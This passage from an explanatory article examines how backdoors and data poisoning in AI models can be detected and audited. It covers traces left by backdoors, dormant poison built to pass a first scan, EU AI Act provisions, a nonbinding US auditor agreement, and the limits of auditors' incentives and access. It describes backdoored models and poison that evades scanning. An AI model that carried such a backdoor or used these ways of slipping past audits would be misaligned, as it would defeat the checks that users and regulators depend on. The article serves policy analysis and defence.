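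Installing a backdoor sometimes left other traces. In some of the ToxScreen models, scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, changed by up to 10 percent, while other abilities hardly changed. But Hughes and colleagues measured this by comparing the models with clean versions, which the auditor in their scenario doesn't have.

A scan also applies only to the model as it was when it was scanned. If the clinic scans an open model in January and fine-tunes it on a new dataset in March, it has to scan again, and dormant poison of the kind Lee and colleagues studied could pass the first scan, as it is designed to. Audits of datasets go out of date too. Re-LAION-5B is still a list of links, so LAION's checks remain valid only for users who compare each downloaded picture with its recorded hash.

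### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act is the main binding law on the subject, and only one of its provisions mentions data poisoning by name. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk AI systems to include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data and on pre-trained components. It also covers inputs designed to make a model err, which could be read to include a planted web page.

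The provision applies only to high-risk systems, and whether the clinic's chatbot counts as one would depend on what the clinic uses it for. It also doesn't take effect until 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for the rest, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*. The phrase "where appropriate" leaves the provider much room to decide how much checking is enough. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) finds legal shortcomings in both Article 15 and Article 55, which covers the most powerful general-purpose models. Article 55 requires the providers of those models to test them against attacks and protect them with adequate cybersecurity, but it doesn't name training data as something to check.

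Every provider of a general-purpose model, including the companies behind the main chatbots, must also publish a summary of the model's training content. In the template, providers describe their public and private datasets, text crawled from the web, users' data and synthetic data, and explain how they respected copyright and removed illegal content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls the template a "common minimal baseline". The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply (datos.gob.es, 2025).

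The public summaries of training content are meant to help people enforce copyright and data-protection rights, so they are of little use against poisoning. A provider can accurately state that it used Common Crawl without having checked any of its pages. Providers were also slow to start complying. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched exhaustively and found only five summaries by 12 January 2026. None came from a major provider, although several major providers had released updated models by then.

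At that time the Commission could not yet enforce the rules. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It could use these powers to investigate suspected poisoning. They do not require it to inspect training data routinely, so an investigation would probably begin only after someone outside noticed a problem.

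### Auditors hired by the companies

In the United States, the equivalent commitments are voluntary. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX met officials of the Trump administration's AI task force in early December 2026 and agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that they also set January deadlines for control standards and board reviews. A Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes the agreement as "nonbinding".

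None of these goals is specifically about data sources, but the control standards could cover them, for example by requiring a company to record where each part of its training data came from.

| Measure | Who it covers | Binding | Date | Checks on data sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | Yes | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Measures against data poisoning, "where appropriate" |
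| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Yes | Since August 2025 | Not named |
| AI Act, training summaries | Providers of general-purpose models | Yes | Since August 2025, or from August 2027 for older models | Disclosure of sources only |
| US agreement | Six companies | No | Auditors by 31 December 2026 | Not named |

The companies will choose and presumably pay the American auditors. An auditor who wants the contract renewed has a reason to avoid awkward findings, as financial auditors do. Professional rules, legal liability and published opinions limit this problem in financial audits, but AI audits have few established equivalents. It would help if someone other than the company chose the auditor, or if the auditor could publish findings without the company's approval.

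The auditor's access will matter at least as much as who pays her. A company might reasonably refuse to let an outsider copy its training data, which is a trade secret and may contain personal information, but it could let her search the data on its own computers. If her contract only allows her to chat with the model, she will be in the same position as the team that failed in Anthropic's auditing game.
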